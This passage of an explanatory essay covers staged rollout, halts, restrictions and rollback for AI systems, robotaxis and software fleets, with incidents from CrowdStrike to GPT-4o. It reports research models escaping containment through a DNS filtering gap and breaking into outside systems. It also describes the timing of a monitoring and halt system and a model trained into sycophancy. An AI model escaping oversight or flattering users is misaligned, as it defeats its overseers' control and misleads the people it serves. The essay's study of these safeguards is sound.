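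The paper's own rule adds a second sample of cases for every update, and both the evaluator and a more trustworthy procedure score it. The rule uses the difference between their scores to estimate how much the evaluator overstates the gain, and subtracts a cautious estimate from the apparent gain. It accepted no harmful update in any of these conditions. With 5,000 cases it rejected between a quarter and a half of the helpful updates, but with 20,000 it accepted them all.

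The rule depends on the second sample being representative. In another run, the evaluator overrated updates by 0.25 in the real test but by only 0.05 in that sample, and the rule let a harmful update through in all 3,000 campaigns. An operator could make this mistake by checking the evaluator on short questions and then using it on long tasks, and a canary judged by the same evaluator wouldn't help.

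The method also requires a lot of scoring. In the paper's planning example, the first update needs about 85,000 cases for each measured skill and the hundredth needs about 232,000, and the trustworthy procedure has to score four-fifths of them. Scoring that many is practical when a program can check the answers, as it can for much computer code, but hardly practical when people have to judge them.

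### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The best-known failure to stage an update involved ordinary security software, CrowdStrike's Falcon, which watches computers for signs of attack. In 2024, Falcon received two kinds of update. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new program code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone. Customers could stay one or two versions behind. But the company released new detection rules, which it classed as configuration data rather than code, without stages because it had designed them as a fast response to new kinds of attack.

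At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released two new sets of rules for Falcon, its security program, on Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the rule format had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This fault had been in the program since a release in February, but it had done no harm because every earlier rule accepted anything in the 21st field. One of the new rules required something specific there, so the program tried to read a 21st value that did not exist. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed Windows.

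Several checks had missed the mismatch. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all of which accepted anything in the last field. A stress test in March had the same gap. The validator, a program that inspects new rules before release, was written on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike said it trusted the new rules partly because four earlier sets had worked well on customers' computers.

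CrowdStrike withdrew the rules at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing them. By then they had crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to a Microsoft figure cited in TechTarget's article *CrowdStrike*. Withdrawing the rules did not help computers already stuck in a loop of crashes and restarts. About 99 percent of Falcon's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

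A canary of a few dozen machines would very probably have revealed this fault in minutes. An affected computer crashed the next time Windows sent Falcon a message of the relevant type, so r was close to one per machine. Changes to an AI system's prompts, filters and routing rules are configuration updates too, so an operator that stages new weights but changes the prompt everywhere at once leaves the same gap.

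CrowdStrike has since closed this gap by sending new rules to a canary and then through successive *rings*, its term for growing groups of machines, with time after each to collect data. Its *One Year Later* (2025) reports that by July 2025 Falcon could also detect a crash loop and put itself into a safe mode. Customers could set separate schedules for test machines and critical systems, or hold a machine on one version of the rules. Microsoft requires security vendors in its partner programme to release updates gradually in rings and monitor them, according to *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). Microsoft also announced a preview of tools that let security programs run outside the kernel, where a crash does less damage.

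### The Jeep hybrid update, October 2025

On Friday 10 October 2025, Jeep sent an over-the-air update to hybrid Wranglers, and some of them then lost power while moving. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), the manufacturer, FCA US, says the update affected the telematics module, which connects the car to the network. Incomplete communication between that module and the processor that controls the hybrid drive could make the processor reset, and the car could then lose drive power without warning. FCA US recalled 24,238 vehicles and estimated that all of them had the defect. It knew of no crashes or injuries as of 15 October.

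The fault appeared on the road, after the update had installed. The Stack's *Jeep software update bricks vehicles, leaves owners stranded* describes one owner who installed the update on Friday night and then, after reading warnings online, tested the car in a parking lot. It drove for about half a mile before it lost power and would not go back into drive. This car would have passed a check that covered only whether the software had installed correctly. A canary group would have needed to be driven to reveal the fault, but not for long. If one updated car in 100 lost power on its first day, driving 300 cars for a day would have given a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

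The Stack also reported that Jeep's support staff told owners on a forum to keep deferring the update, and that the company had cancelled it on the day of release. FCA US's safety compliance office opened its investigation only on 14 October, the same day NHTSA telephoned to say it had more than 200 complaints. Support staff had the relevant information days before the safety office acted on it, so a stop condition needs a way for the people who hear about faults to alert the people who investigate them.

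Cancelling the release did not repair cars that already had the software. The owner in the parking lot received a repair over the air on Sunday. *Jeep Wrangler 4xe Owners Still Waiting for Answers* (Hurd, 2025) described a second update that reportedly restored the earlier software. Owners could not tell which version they had, because the faulty package did not change the version number on the display. FCA US called its interim measure a change to a "backend policy". On 23 October, FCA US told dealers that a stop-sale order covered the affected cars and that the company was still developing the final remedy (*New Safety Recall Advanced Communication*, 2025).

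### What stages miss

A canary release can't reveal very rare faults in a reasonable time. If a fault occurs once per 10 million miles, the hypothetical fleet would need to run the new version on every car for 100 days to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Running it on 1 percent of the cars would take 27 years for the same chance. For faults this rare, operators have to rely on simulation, warning signs such as near misses, and a quick response after the full release.

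A canary release can also miss harms that develop slowly. An update that wears out a battery over a year, or gradually fills an agent's memory with errors, looks harmless for the first two weeks. Waiting longer helps only if someone is measuring the relevant effects. The results may even look favourable, as they did when OpenAI tested the flattering GPT-4o update before its general release.

Some conditions never occur during the canary. The 3/r rule applies only to the conditions that the canary meets, so a robotaxi company that tests an update in Phoenix in June learns nothing about how the update handles ice, even after millions of miles. The faulty code in CrowdStrike's February release went through every stage and then ran on customers' computers for more than four months before a rule arrived that triggered it. Operators can choose a canary that covers more cities, seasons and hardware,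 and they can simulate conditions that are out of season, but they can't include a trigger that nobody has thought of.

Other faults appear only when most of the fleet has changed. If 30 cars all use the same side street as a shortcut, they may cause no trouble, but 3,000 cars could block it. Similarly, a central server that copes with 30 cars reconnecting after an update may fail when thousands reconnect at once. Spreading the last stages over several days makes the server less likely to fail, but it doesn't reduce the risk of blocking the street.

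Finally, a fleet can slowly get worse even if every update passes its tests. If the operator lets each version score one percentage point lower than the one before it, ten updates can lower the score by ten points. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends testing each version's important skills against a fixed reference version instead. When the operator replaces the reference, it tests the new one against the old and adds any permitted loss to a running total.

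### Urgent security repairs

Staging is hardest to justify when attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability, because every machine waiting for the patch stays open to attack. The release can also increase the risk to those machines if customers hold the software on their own devices, because attackers can compare the old and new files to work out what the patch fixes.

CrowdStrike therefore had a serious reason for skipping stages, but a very short canary still seems worthwhile on a rough estimate. Suppose attackers compromise 0.1 percent of unrepaired machines a day in a fleet of 10,000, and one repair in 500 crashes every machine that installs it. Releasing to the whole fleet at once crashes 20 machines on average. Holding the repair back for two weeks lets attackers compromise about 140. A two-hour canary on 100 machines lets them compromise fewer than one on average, and it reveals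 a crash like CrowdStrike's before the repair spreads. If a crash and a break-in are equally bad, the short canary is by far the best of the three options.

It would miss a fault that crashes one machine in 10,000 each day. But that fault would crash only about one of the fleet's machines a day, while the attackers were taking ten, so the operator should release the repair anyway and correct the fault later. The balance is different for a car that may lose power on a motorway, where a crash can kill someone.

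An operator can also gain time to install an update by restricting what the fleet does. Waymo could take two weeks to install its construction-zone repair in June 2026 because it had already limited freeway driving. CrowdStrike's customers can now delay new rules on their critical systems. The delay protects those systems from a bad update but leaves them without the newest defences for longer, and they may be the systems attackers most want to reach.

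## Choosing whether to stop, restrict, roll back or fix forward

An operator usually has to respond to a fault before anyone fully understands it. The operator can stop the fleet, restrict it, roll it back or fix it forward, and each response works only against certain faults.

| Response | Speed | Faults it can stop | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Seconds on servers; longer for machines that must first reach a safe place | Any fault, even an undiagnosed one, while the halt lasts | Users lose the whole service; a stopped machine may itself be a hazard |
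| Scope restriction | Minutes to a day | Those tied to the places, tasks or users that the operator bars | Users lose part of the service; the operator may bar the wrong things |
| Rollback | Minutes for a hosted model; often days for machines | Those that the update introduced | Old faults return; users lose the update's improvements, including security repairs |
| Fix forward | Hours for a changed setting; often weeks for new driving software | Those that engineers have diagnosed correctly | Harm continues in the meantime; a hurried repair may add new faults |

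Suppose hospital delivery robots start bumping into glass doors the week after an update. Stopping the robots ends the collisions at once, but nurses must then carry the medicine. Keeping the robots out of corridors with glass doors also works if glass is the cause. Rollback helps only if the old software could detect the doors. If the hospital installed the doors that same week, the old version will hit them too.

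Restrictions usually disrupt users the least. When Waymo kept its cars off freeways in June 2026, it continued normal service on surface streets, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

Operators can also use several responses in turn. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks, which the company first gave to a limited group of its staff. They saw new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then used the failures to build new tests and improve the model. In 2025, it tried a quick change to GPT-4o's system prompt before rolling the model back.

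### Deployment corrections

O'Brien and colleagues gave an early account of these choices for AI models in September 2023. They use the term *deployment corrections* for the ways a developer can limit or withdraw a model after release, and borrow much of their procedure from cybersecurity.

Most of their toolkit consists of scope restrictions, which can be narrowly targeted. Besides filtering outputs and capping requests, a developer can shorten the model's context window, stop customers from training their own variants, or prevent the model from browsing the web. It can also keep an *allowlist* of approved users who retain access when everyone else loses it. Shutdown also varies in severity. The developer can take the model off the market, cut power to its servers, destroy the model, or bar its return until independent reviewers approve it.

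One of the paper's hypothetical cases shows a restriction working. A company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour can now run without a break. Some people use them to try to destabilise a small country, and a network of agents starts stealing trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services.

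In another case, restricting access isn't enough. Attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that get past a second company's filters, and that company can't patch the holes fast enough. It considers keeping the service open for approved customers, but restricting access by user only works if the company knows who is using each account, and it decides that the attackers could break into those accounts. It therefore withdraws its own model from everybody.

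The toolkit does not list rollback separately. The paper is mainly about catastrophic misuse, and an older model may be nearly as useful to an attacker as the new one.

The procedure around the toolkit has four stages:

1. *Preparation.* The developer identifies threats, decides what will trigger a correction and who will make the decision, and arranges fallbacks for customers.
2. *Monitoring and analysis.* Staff collect data on how the model behaves and how people use it, and they pass worrying cases to the people who can act.
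3. *Execution.* The developer judges how serious the incident is, applies the correction, switches customers to their fallbacks and informs the authorities.
4. *Recovery and follow-up.* Engineers repair and retest the model, the developer restores service, and everyone involved reviews what went wrong.

AI companies have since adopted much of this, though not necessarily because of the paper. Many have written triggers in advance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists commitments to stop deployment if dangerous capabilities appear before the right safeguards are in place. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, OpenAI uses allowlists to limit stronger cybersecurity and life-science abilities to vetted professionals, filters requests for help with cyberattacks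 or biological weapons, and investigates failed safeguards even when they caused no harm.

Whether a company would shut down a popular model is less certain. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. They expect companies to hesitate more once customers have built on a model, and to worry that less careful competitors will take those customers.

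### When rollback beats fixing forward

Suppose an operator has decided to keep the fleet running and must choose between rolling back and waiting for a repair. Rolling back is better when

(hₙ − hₒ) × (F − R) > C

Here hₙ and hₒ are the numbers of harmful events per day with the new and old versions, F is the number of days until a repair reaches the fleet, and R is the number of days a rollback takes. C is the cost of switching, measured in equivalent harmful events. The left side is the harm that rollback avoids, because the fleet runs the old version instead of the new one for F − R days.

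Suppose the new version causes 4 events a day and the old one caused 1, and that reverting takes 1 day while a repair takes 14. Rolling back would lead to 4 events on the first day and 13 over the next 13 days, or 17 in total. Fixing forward would lead to 4 events a day for 14 days, or 56. Rollback therefore avoids 39 events, and it is worth doing if the switch itself does less harm than those 39 events would.

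The answer depends heavily on the old version:

| Old version's events per day | Total with rollback | Total with fixing forward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 56 |
| 3 | 43 | 56 |
| 4 | 56 | 56 |
| 6 | 82 | 56 |

If the old version was worse, perhaps because the update had repaired a serious fault, rolling back adds 26 events. If the old version caused 3 events a day, rolling back prevents only 13, a gain that disruption from switching could easily cancel. C should include failed installations, lost service and the second switch when the repair arrives. It is usually small for a hosted model and can be large for cars. Events also need weights, since one injury matters more than many late deliveries.

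Operators rarely know the rates this well. If four events occur on the first day, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is about 1.1 to 10.2 a day. At the low end, rollback would prevent about one event, and at the high end about 120. The true rate is likely to be lower than the first day's count, because operators start investigating after unusually bad days. A week of data would narrow the range, but if the true rates are 4 and 1, waiting that week would allow 21 extra events, so it makes little sense to wait for certainty when switching has few drawbacks.

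The old version's rate can be harder to estimate because nobody has run it lately. Suppose a hospital has replaced its lifts since it last ran the old robot software. There is a four in five chance that the old software still causes 1 event a day, and a one in five chance that it can't handle the new lifts and causes 20. Rolling back is then the better choice in four cases out of five, but it leads to about 66 events on average, against 56 for fixing forward. Trying the old software on a few robots for a day first would be better than either. If the trial reliably shows whether the old software can handle the lifts, and the hospital rolls back only if it can, the average falls to about 27 events, including those on the day of the trial.

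The repair date is uncertain too, and engineers often need longer than they expect. If the repair in the original example takes 28 days instead of 14, fixing forward leads to 112 events and rolling back leads to 31. Each day of delay adds 4 events if the operator fixes forward and 1 if it rolls back, so an operator that doubts its engineers' schedule has an extra reason to roll back.

A good restriction can change the decision. If 90 percent of the new version's events happen in one type of place, barring the fleet from those places cuts the rate from 4 a day to 0.4. This is lower than the old version's rate, so the operator should keep the new version and wait for the repair, unless the same restriction would also make the old version safer. The operator can expect about 6 events in 14 days, but users lose some of the service.

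### Waymo's flooded roads

Waymo used a restriction in this way in spring 2026, when it had no software repair to install. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reported that the flood washed the car into Salado Creek and that nobody was hurt.

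Waymo's tighter weather limits and changed maps reached all 3,791 affected cars that same day. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) dates the start of the recall to 24 April, four days later. Waymo also temporarily stopped carrying passengers in San Antonio, while the rest of the fleet kept operating under the new restrictions. Electrek (2026) reported in May that the company expected to resume service in San Antonio after reviewing its flood procedures.

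Electrek also described the recall as an over-the-air fix, but the cars had received only these interim changes. NHTSA told Waymo to amend its filing to describe the final remedy.

Rolling back may not have helped. Waymo's filing describes the defective component as both generations of its driving system before the changes of 20 April, and doesn't limit the fault to a recent release. If the earlier versions would also have driven into the water, hₒ was no lower than hₙ.

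The weather limits had drawbacks. Passengers lose rides in bad weather, when many of them especially want a taxi. The limits also work only if Waymo knows where the danger is, and water can remain on a road after the rain has stopped. Mapping flood-prone stretches can help, but only for those somebody has identified.

### Pausing training and withdrawing a model

News reports often use "pause" both for halting training and for withdrawing a deployed model. Halting training stops work on a future version, but customers go on using the current one, so any fault in it remains. Withdrawing a deployed model takes it away from customers, though the developer may continue training its successor.

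OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 policy on dangerous capabilities, separates decisions about deployment from decisions about development. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, the policy also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

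OpenAI's pauses in 2026 affected model development. In July, models that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped from its research network and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet. It soon restored a limited way to execute code, then examined the other jobs one by one. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

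Another escape followed on 20 September. A research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

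OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, and it planned a new run with better alignment.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out different protections for research, use by staff and public release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's central halt system for research. The system tracks every research job that runs a model and stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. According to 日本時事新聞, the delay arises because servers briefly store the result of each permission check. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

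The 35 seconds begin when a person or an automated system decides to stop the job. Under the targets OpenAI published in August, the monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false before they are expected to pause the job. If both steps take the full time, the halt adds about 1 percent to that hour, so faster detection and decisions would help far more than a faster halt. In one clear case, when monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, OpenAI now stops the job automatically.

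The figure also applies only to research. It does not show how fast OpenAI could withdraw a model from ChatGPT, where it would have to consider the customers who depend on it.

Developers can also halt training without an incident, as Anthropic did later in the year. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A pause like this mostly sets a company back against its competitors, whereas withdrawing a model can disrupt users such as hospitals within hours.

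### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping an AI system is safe only if the system is safe while stopped. A research model that stops producing text harms nobody, but a self-driving car that stops in a junction can block an ambulance.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and by the company's count its cars passed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed, and cars waited in the streets and added to traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day.

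Nobody ordered the cars to stop at those junctions. Each followed a cautious rule that makes sense for a single car but failed when many cars applied it together. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute, which is more than enough for the 5 they receive on an ordinary day. In a power cut they receive 30, so the queue grows by 10 a minute. After 15 minutes, 150 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait seven and a half minutes.

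Waymo chose to fix forward. It said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. The change would make the fleet safer by having the cars stop less often.

The right default when a control system fails also depends on the fleet. OpenAI designed Control Room so that research models stop producing output if Control Room fails. That suits research, where an unnecessary stop wastes computing time. In a robotaxi fleet, the same design could strand hundreds of cars when one server fails, which is one possible explanation for the stoppage in Wuhan in March 2026. A car needs enough software on board to find a safe place to stop without help from the control system.

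An immediate stop can do more harm than the fault. Suppose faulty software causes 4 collisions a day in a fleet of 3,000 cars, and a car that stops dead in its lane has a 1 in 500 chance of being hit. Stopping the whole fleet at once would cause about 6 collisions, more than another day of driving with the fault. It would be safer to refuse new passengers, let current trips finish if the fault allows, and send the cars to park. Whoever is authorised to halt the fleet therefore needs more than one kind of stop, with the immediate stop reserved for faults that make even a short drive to the kerb too dangerous.

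Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause harm. If an operator halts an agent after it has taken money from one account but before it has paid it into another, the customer is left without the money until somebody notices. To avoid this, the operator can mark points in each task where stopping is safe and let the agent reach the next one before halting it. But if an agent is attacking another company's systems, the operator should cut it off at once and deal with the unfinished work afterwards.

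## Carrying out a rollback

A rollback is also a release, usually a hurried one, of software that hasn't run for a while. It can go wrong in most of the ways a new version can, so operators need to write down and practise the procedure before anything breaks.

### The procedure

The operator should first stop all other changes to the fleet, because it can't tell whether a rollback is working while other updates are arriving. When a faulty configuration disrupted Microsoft's Azure cloud service on 29 October 2025, the company blocked further configuration changes and then restored the "last known good" configuration across its fleet in phases, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*. The restoration began at 17:40 UTC, and Microsoft declared the outage over shortly after midnight.

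Next, the operator chooses the version to return to. The version just before the latest update may already contain the fault, so engineers can check by replaying a failed case on older versions. If the fault shows up reliably, they can rule out half the remaining releases with each test and find the first bad one among 16 in four tests.

The old version must also work with current data and tools. The hospital robots in the sample record above store their notes in format 7. If the previous release reads only format 6, it can't read the notes the robots have written since the update, and the operator must convert those notes or do without them. The old software may also send commands the lifts no longer accept. A trial on one robot, with a copy of the current data, would reveal both problems.

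A hosted service needs spare servers too, because the old version has to be running before it can take over. Suppose a service needs 1,000 servers and has 100 spare. Engineers load the old version onto the spare servers, move a tenth of the traffic to them, then repeat with the 100 servers this frees. This takes ten steps, or five hours if each step takes half an hour. With 250 spare servers, it would take four steps and two hours. A host can redirect all traffic within minutes only if the old version is still loaded on enough servers, so it makes sense to keep it loaded for the first few days after an update.

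Reinstalling software can erase the evidence that engineers need to find the cause of the fault. Before rolling back the first machine, the operator should copy the logs, any memory the system has written, and the faulty version.

Unless the fault is very dangerous, the operator should roll back a small share of the fleet first and compare it with the rest before continuing.

Each machine should then report a hash of the software it is running. If 2,940 of 3,000 robots report the old version, the other 60 may be switched off with the faulty version still installed, and the operator should keep them out of service until they revert. Someone must also check that the original problem has stopped. ITPro's *Microsoft suffers second global outage in a week* describes two outages that Microsoft linked to recent updates. Reverting the update eased the second outage but did not immediately end the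 first.

Rollback tools can break along with the release. TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* quotes Microsoft's account of an older outage, in which a defect in its deployment system sent a release to every ring at once, including those meant to wait for test results. Within minutes, Microsoft tried to roll back automatically. But the same defect had corrupted the deployment data, so engineers had to revert by hand, which took much longer. An operator should have a second way to revert that doesn't depend on its normal release system.

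### Why restoring the weights may not be enough

A team that reloads earlier weights may still see the faulty behaviour, because the weights are only one part of a version. For agents, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* also includes persistent memory, orchestration logic (the code that decides which step comes next) and governance constraints, such as limits on permissions, in the version. If the agent rewrote its own prompt while the faulty version was running and the team restores only the weights, the old model will receive the rewritten prompt.

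Restoring older weights does not fix faults elsewhere in the serving system. When Anthropic's routing and compiler faults degraded Claude in August 2025, reloading older weights onto the same servers would have left those faults in place.

Restoring only some parts also creates a combination that nobody has tested. The sample record for the hospital robots has ten parts. If each part can come from either the old release or the new one, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and only two of them have ever run. The operator should therefore normally restore the whole old release. The operator may need to keep some newer parts, such as the current map of the building or a recent security repair, and should test that combination before using it widely.

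Emergency patches need the same care. Suppose engineers add a line to the prompt to stop a new model from flattering people, then later restore the old model and leave the line in. If the old model rarely flattered people, the line could make it curt.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI used both a prompt patch and a rollback to deal with a faulty update in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came about. The company tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data.

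One change added a reward signal (a score the model learns to raise during reinforcement learning) based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter and agree with users.

Changes that look harmless alone can cause harm together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, and two changes each raise the flattering answer's score by 0.6 points. With either change alone, the flattering answer still scores 0.4 points lower, but with both it scores 0.2 points higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

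OpenAI's offline tests of the GPT-4o update generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like the model. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no release test for it. Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand were uneasy about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

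A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped push the model towards flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. If a user is praised for a bad business plan, a rating given that day captures their enjoyment of the praise but not any regret months later.

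OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It watched the results for two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was behaving badly. Besides flattering people, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Some of the service's 500 million weekly users may therefore have had the faulty weights for four days after the release was complete.

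OpenAI then promised to treat problems like deception, unreliability and a bad personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results were good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, but it promised to announce even small updates in future and list their known limitations.

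OpenAI made these promises within days of the rollback, and only later releases can show whether it kept them. The evidence so far is partial. In 2026 OpenAI paused staff access to its model for very long tasks after staff saw failures that its tests had missed, which fits the promise to take hands-on use seriously. Its changelog also shows when it replaced the model behind the name chat-latest. Neither example tests the hardest promise, to hold back an update that users like but testers distrust. Outsiders rarely hear about releases that a company decided against, so to judge this promise they would need OpenAI to publish its sycophancy results and its testers' objections for each update.

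### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

OpenAI noticed its fault within days, while the previous version was still easy to restore. Microsoft had a harder time recovering from a fault in the servers behind Microsoft 365. The faulty software was ordinary code, but the outage also disrupted the company's AI assistant, Copilot. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* dates the outage from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 UTC the next day. Most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, could not reach their mailboxes, although the severity varied by region and time.

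In July, Microsoft updated the gateway servers that carry traffic to its services. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), which quotes the company's preliminary report, says the update fixed an earlier problem and went out in stages over several weeks. The update then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, but it contained a latent fault that caused *lock contention*, in which many processes wait for the same locked resource and work piles up. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, explains that load tests missed the fault because the problem is worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft had tested mainly on weaker machines with fewer.

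About 15 hours before the outage, a problem with Microsoft Teams moved that service's traffic onto the same gateway as Exchange Online. By the time of the outage, nearly 14 percent of the gateway's capacity was out of service and North American traffic was at its daily peak. The preliminary report attributed the lost capacity to an unrelated issue from the day before, but the final report of 20 November attributes it to planned maintenance (Microsoft, 2026). According to the final report, the gateway would normally have coped with all of these conditions.

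With 14 percent of the servers missing, each of the others has to carry about 16 percent more traffic. When some of the remaining servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to healthy servers, which then hit the same fault. In under two hours, more than 80 percent of the gateway servers were unresponsive. If demand stays constant and four in five servers fail, the load on each remaining server is five times its usual level.

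Restarting the servers didn't help for long, because the waiting traffic overwhelmed them again as soon as they came back. Constantin quotes Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, who said the company's normal rollback tools and feature switches could not quickly revert a change from several months earlier. Engineers instead wrote a new update that returned the affected Windows code to its previous behaviour. Some emails never reached their recipients, even after the service recovered, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026).

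### How long an easy rollback stays possible

Rolling back an update becomes harder with time because later updates depend on the change, data accumulates in the new format, and engineers remove the switch that turned the change off and reuse the servers that held the old version. The period in which ordinary tools can still roll back the update may be called the *rollback window*.

Suppose each later update has a 5 percent chance of depending on the change that the operator wants to remove. The chance that the operator can remove the change without breaking a later update is 95 percent after one update, 44 percent after 16 weekly updates, and 7 percent after a year of them. The operator could instead return the whole system to the version from before the change, but would lose every later improvement and security fix.

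A short window is enough for faults that appear quickly, like GPT-4o's flattery. It would not have helped much with Microsoft's fault, which stayed hidden for more than three months, or CrowdStrike's, which did so for more than four. Keeping every old version ready for half a year would be expensive, and each would need regular tests against current data. A cheaper policy is to keep a working off-switch for the riskiest changes, such as those to code that every request passes through, and to practise using it every month or so. For other changes, the operator should expect to write a reversing update under pressure, as Microsoft did, and should know in advance who would write it and how quickly the fleet could install it.

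### An experiment with a simulated robot arm

Some updates make rollback harder as soon as they are installed. Qin and colleagues give the example of a new grasping module that grips 40 percent harder and skips a check of the arm's alignment. Each grasp stays within the force limit, so the robot's safety rules allow it. But the rollback procedure relied on the alignment check, and nobody would discover that the check was missing until they tried to roll back.

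The robot-arm experiment described earlier therefore tested each new module for recovery before activating it. It also tested whether the robot's planner could still use the module, whether existing safety rules covered it, and whether it behaved much like the old one. These first checks accepted all 18 good modules the researchers had prepared and blocked 18 of the 24 faulty ones. The six they missed had faults just below the thresholds, such as a slightly higher rate of anomalies, and the paper reports that shadow running or later monitoring caught them.

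To test rollback, the researchers activated upgraded modules and then disturbed the arm with noisy sensors, a different spread of object positions, delayed movements, or all of these at once. The system monitored for worsening behaviour and tried to restore the previous module. The success rate of about 80 percent given earlier comes from these tests, in which 191 of 240 attempts succeeded. Rates ranged from 78.3 percent, for both noisy sensors alone and the combined disturbance, to 81.7 percent for delayed movements, a difference of two successes in 60 attempts. The experiment therefore gives no real evidence that one kind of disturbance was harder than another, although the paper calls the combined disturbance the hardest condition.

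The researchers also estimated that rollback would have succeeded 58 percent of the time without the recovery check before activation, and 52 percent without monitoring after activation, compared with 80 percent for the full procedure. They based these estimates mainly on logs of the full experiment, so they could have missed ways in which the arm would have behaved differently without those steps.

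A prototype like this can show that checks, monitoring and rollback work together, and it lets researchers inject faults whose causes they know. It can't show how often rollback would succeed in a real fleet. The simulator can restore an earlier state instantly, but a real arm may be pressing on something or holding a glass when the software changes. The researchers also designed the faults to match what their checks look for, and they tested one robot at a time. Rollback still failed about one time in five under these favourable conditions, so a physical robot needs another safe response for when rollback fails, such as holding still until a person arrives.

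### What an agent leaves behind

A rollback doesn't undo what an agent has already done, so the operator has to sort the faulty version's effects by what can still be done about them.

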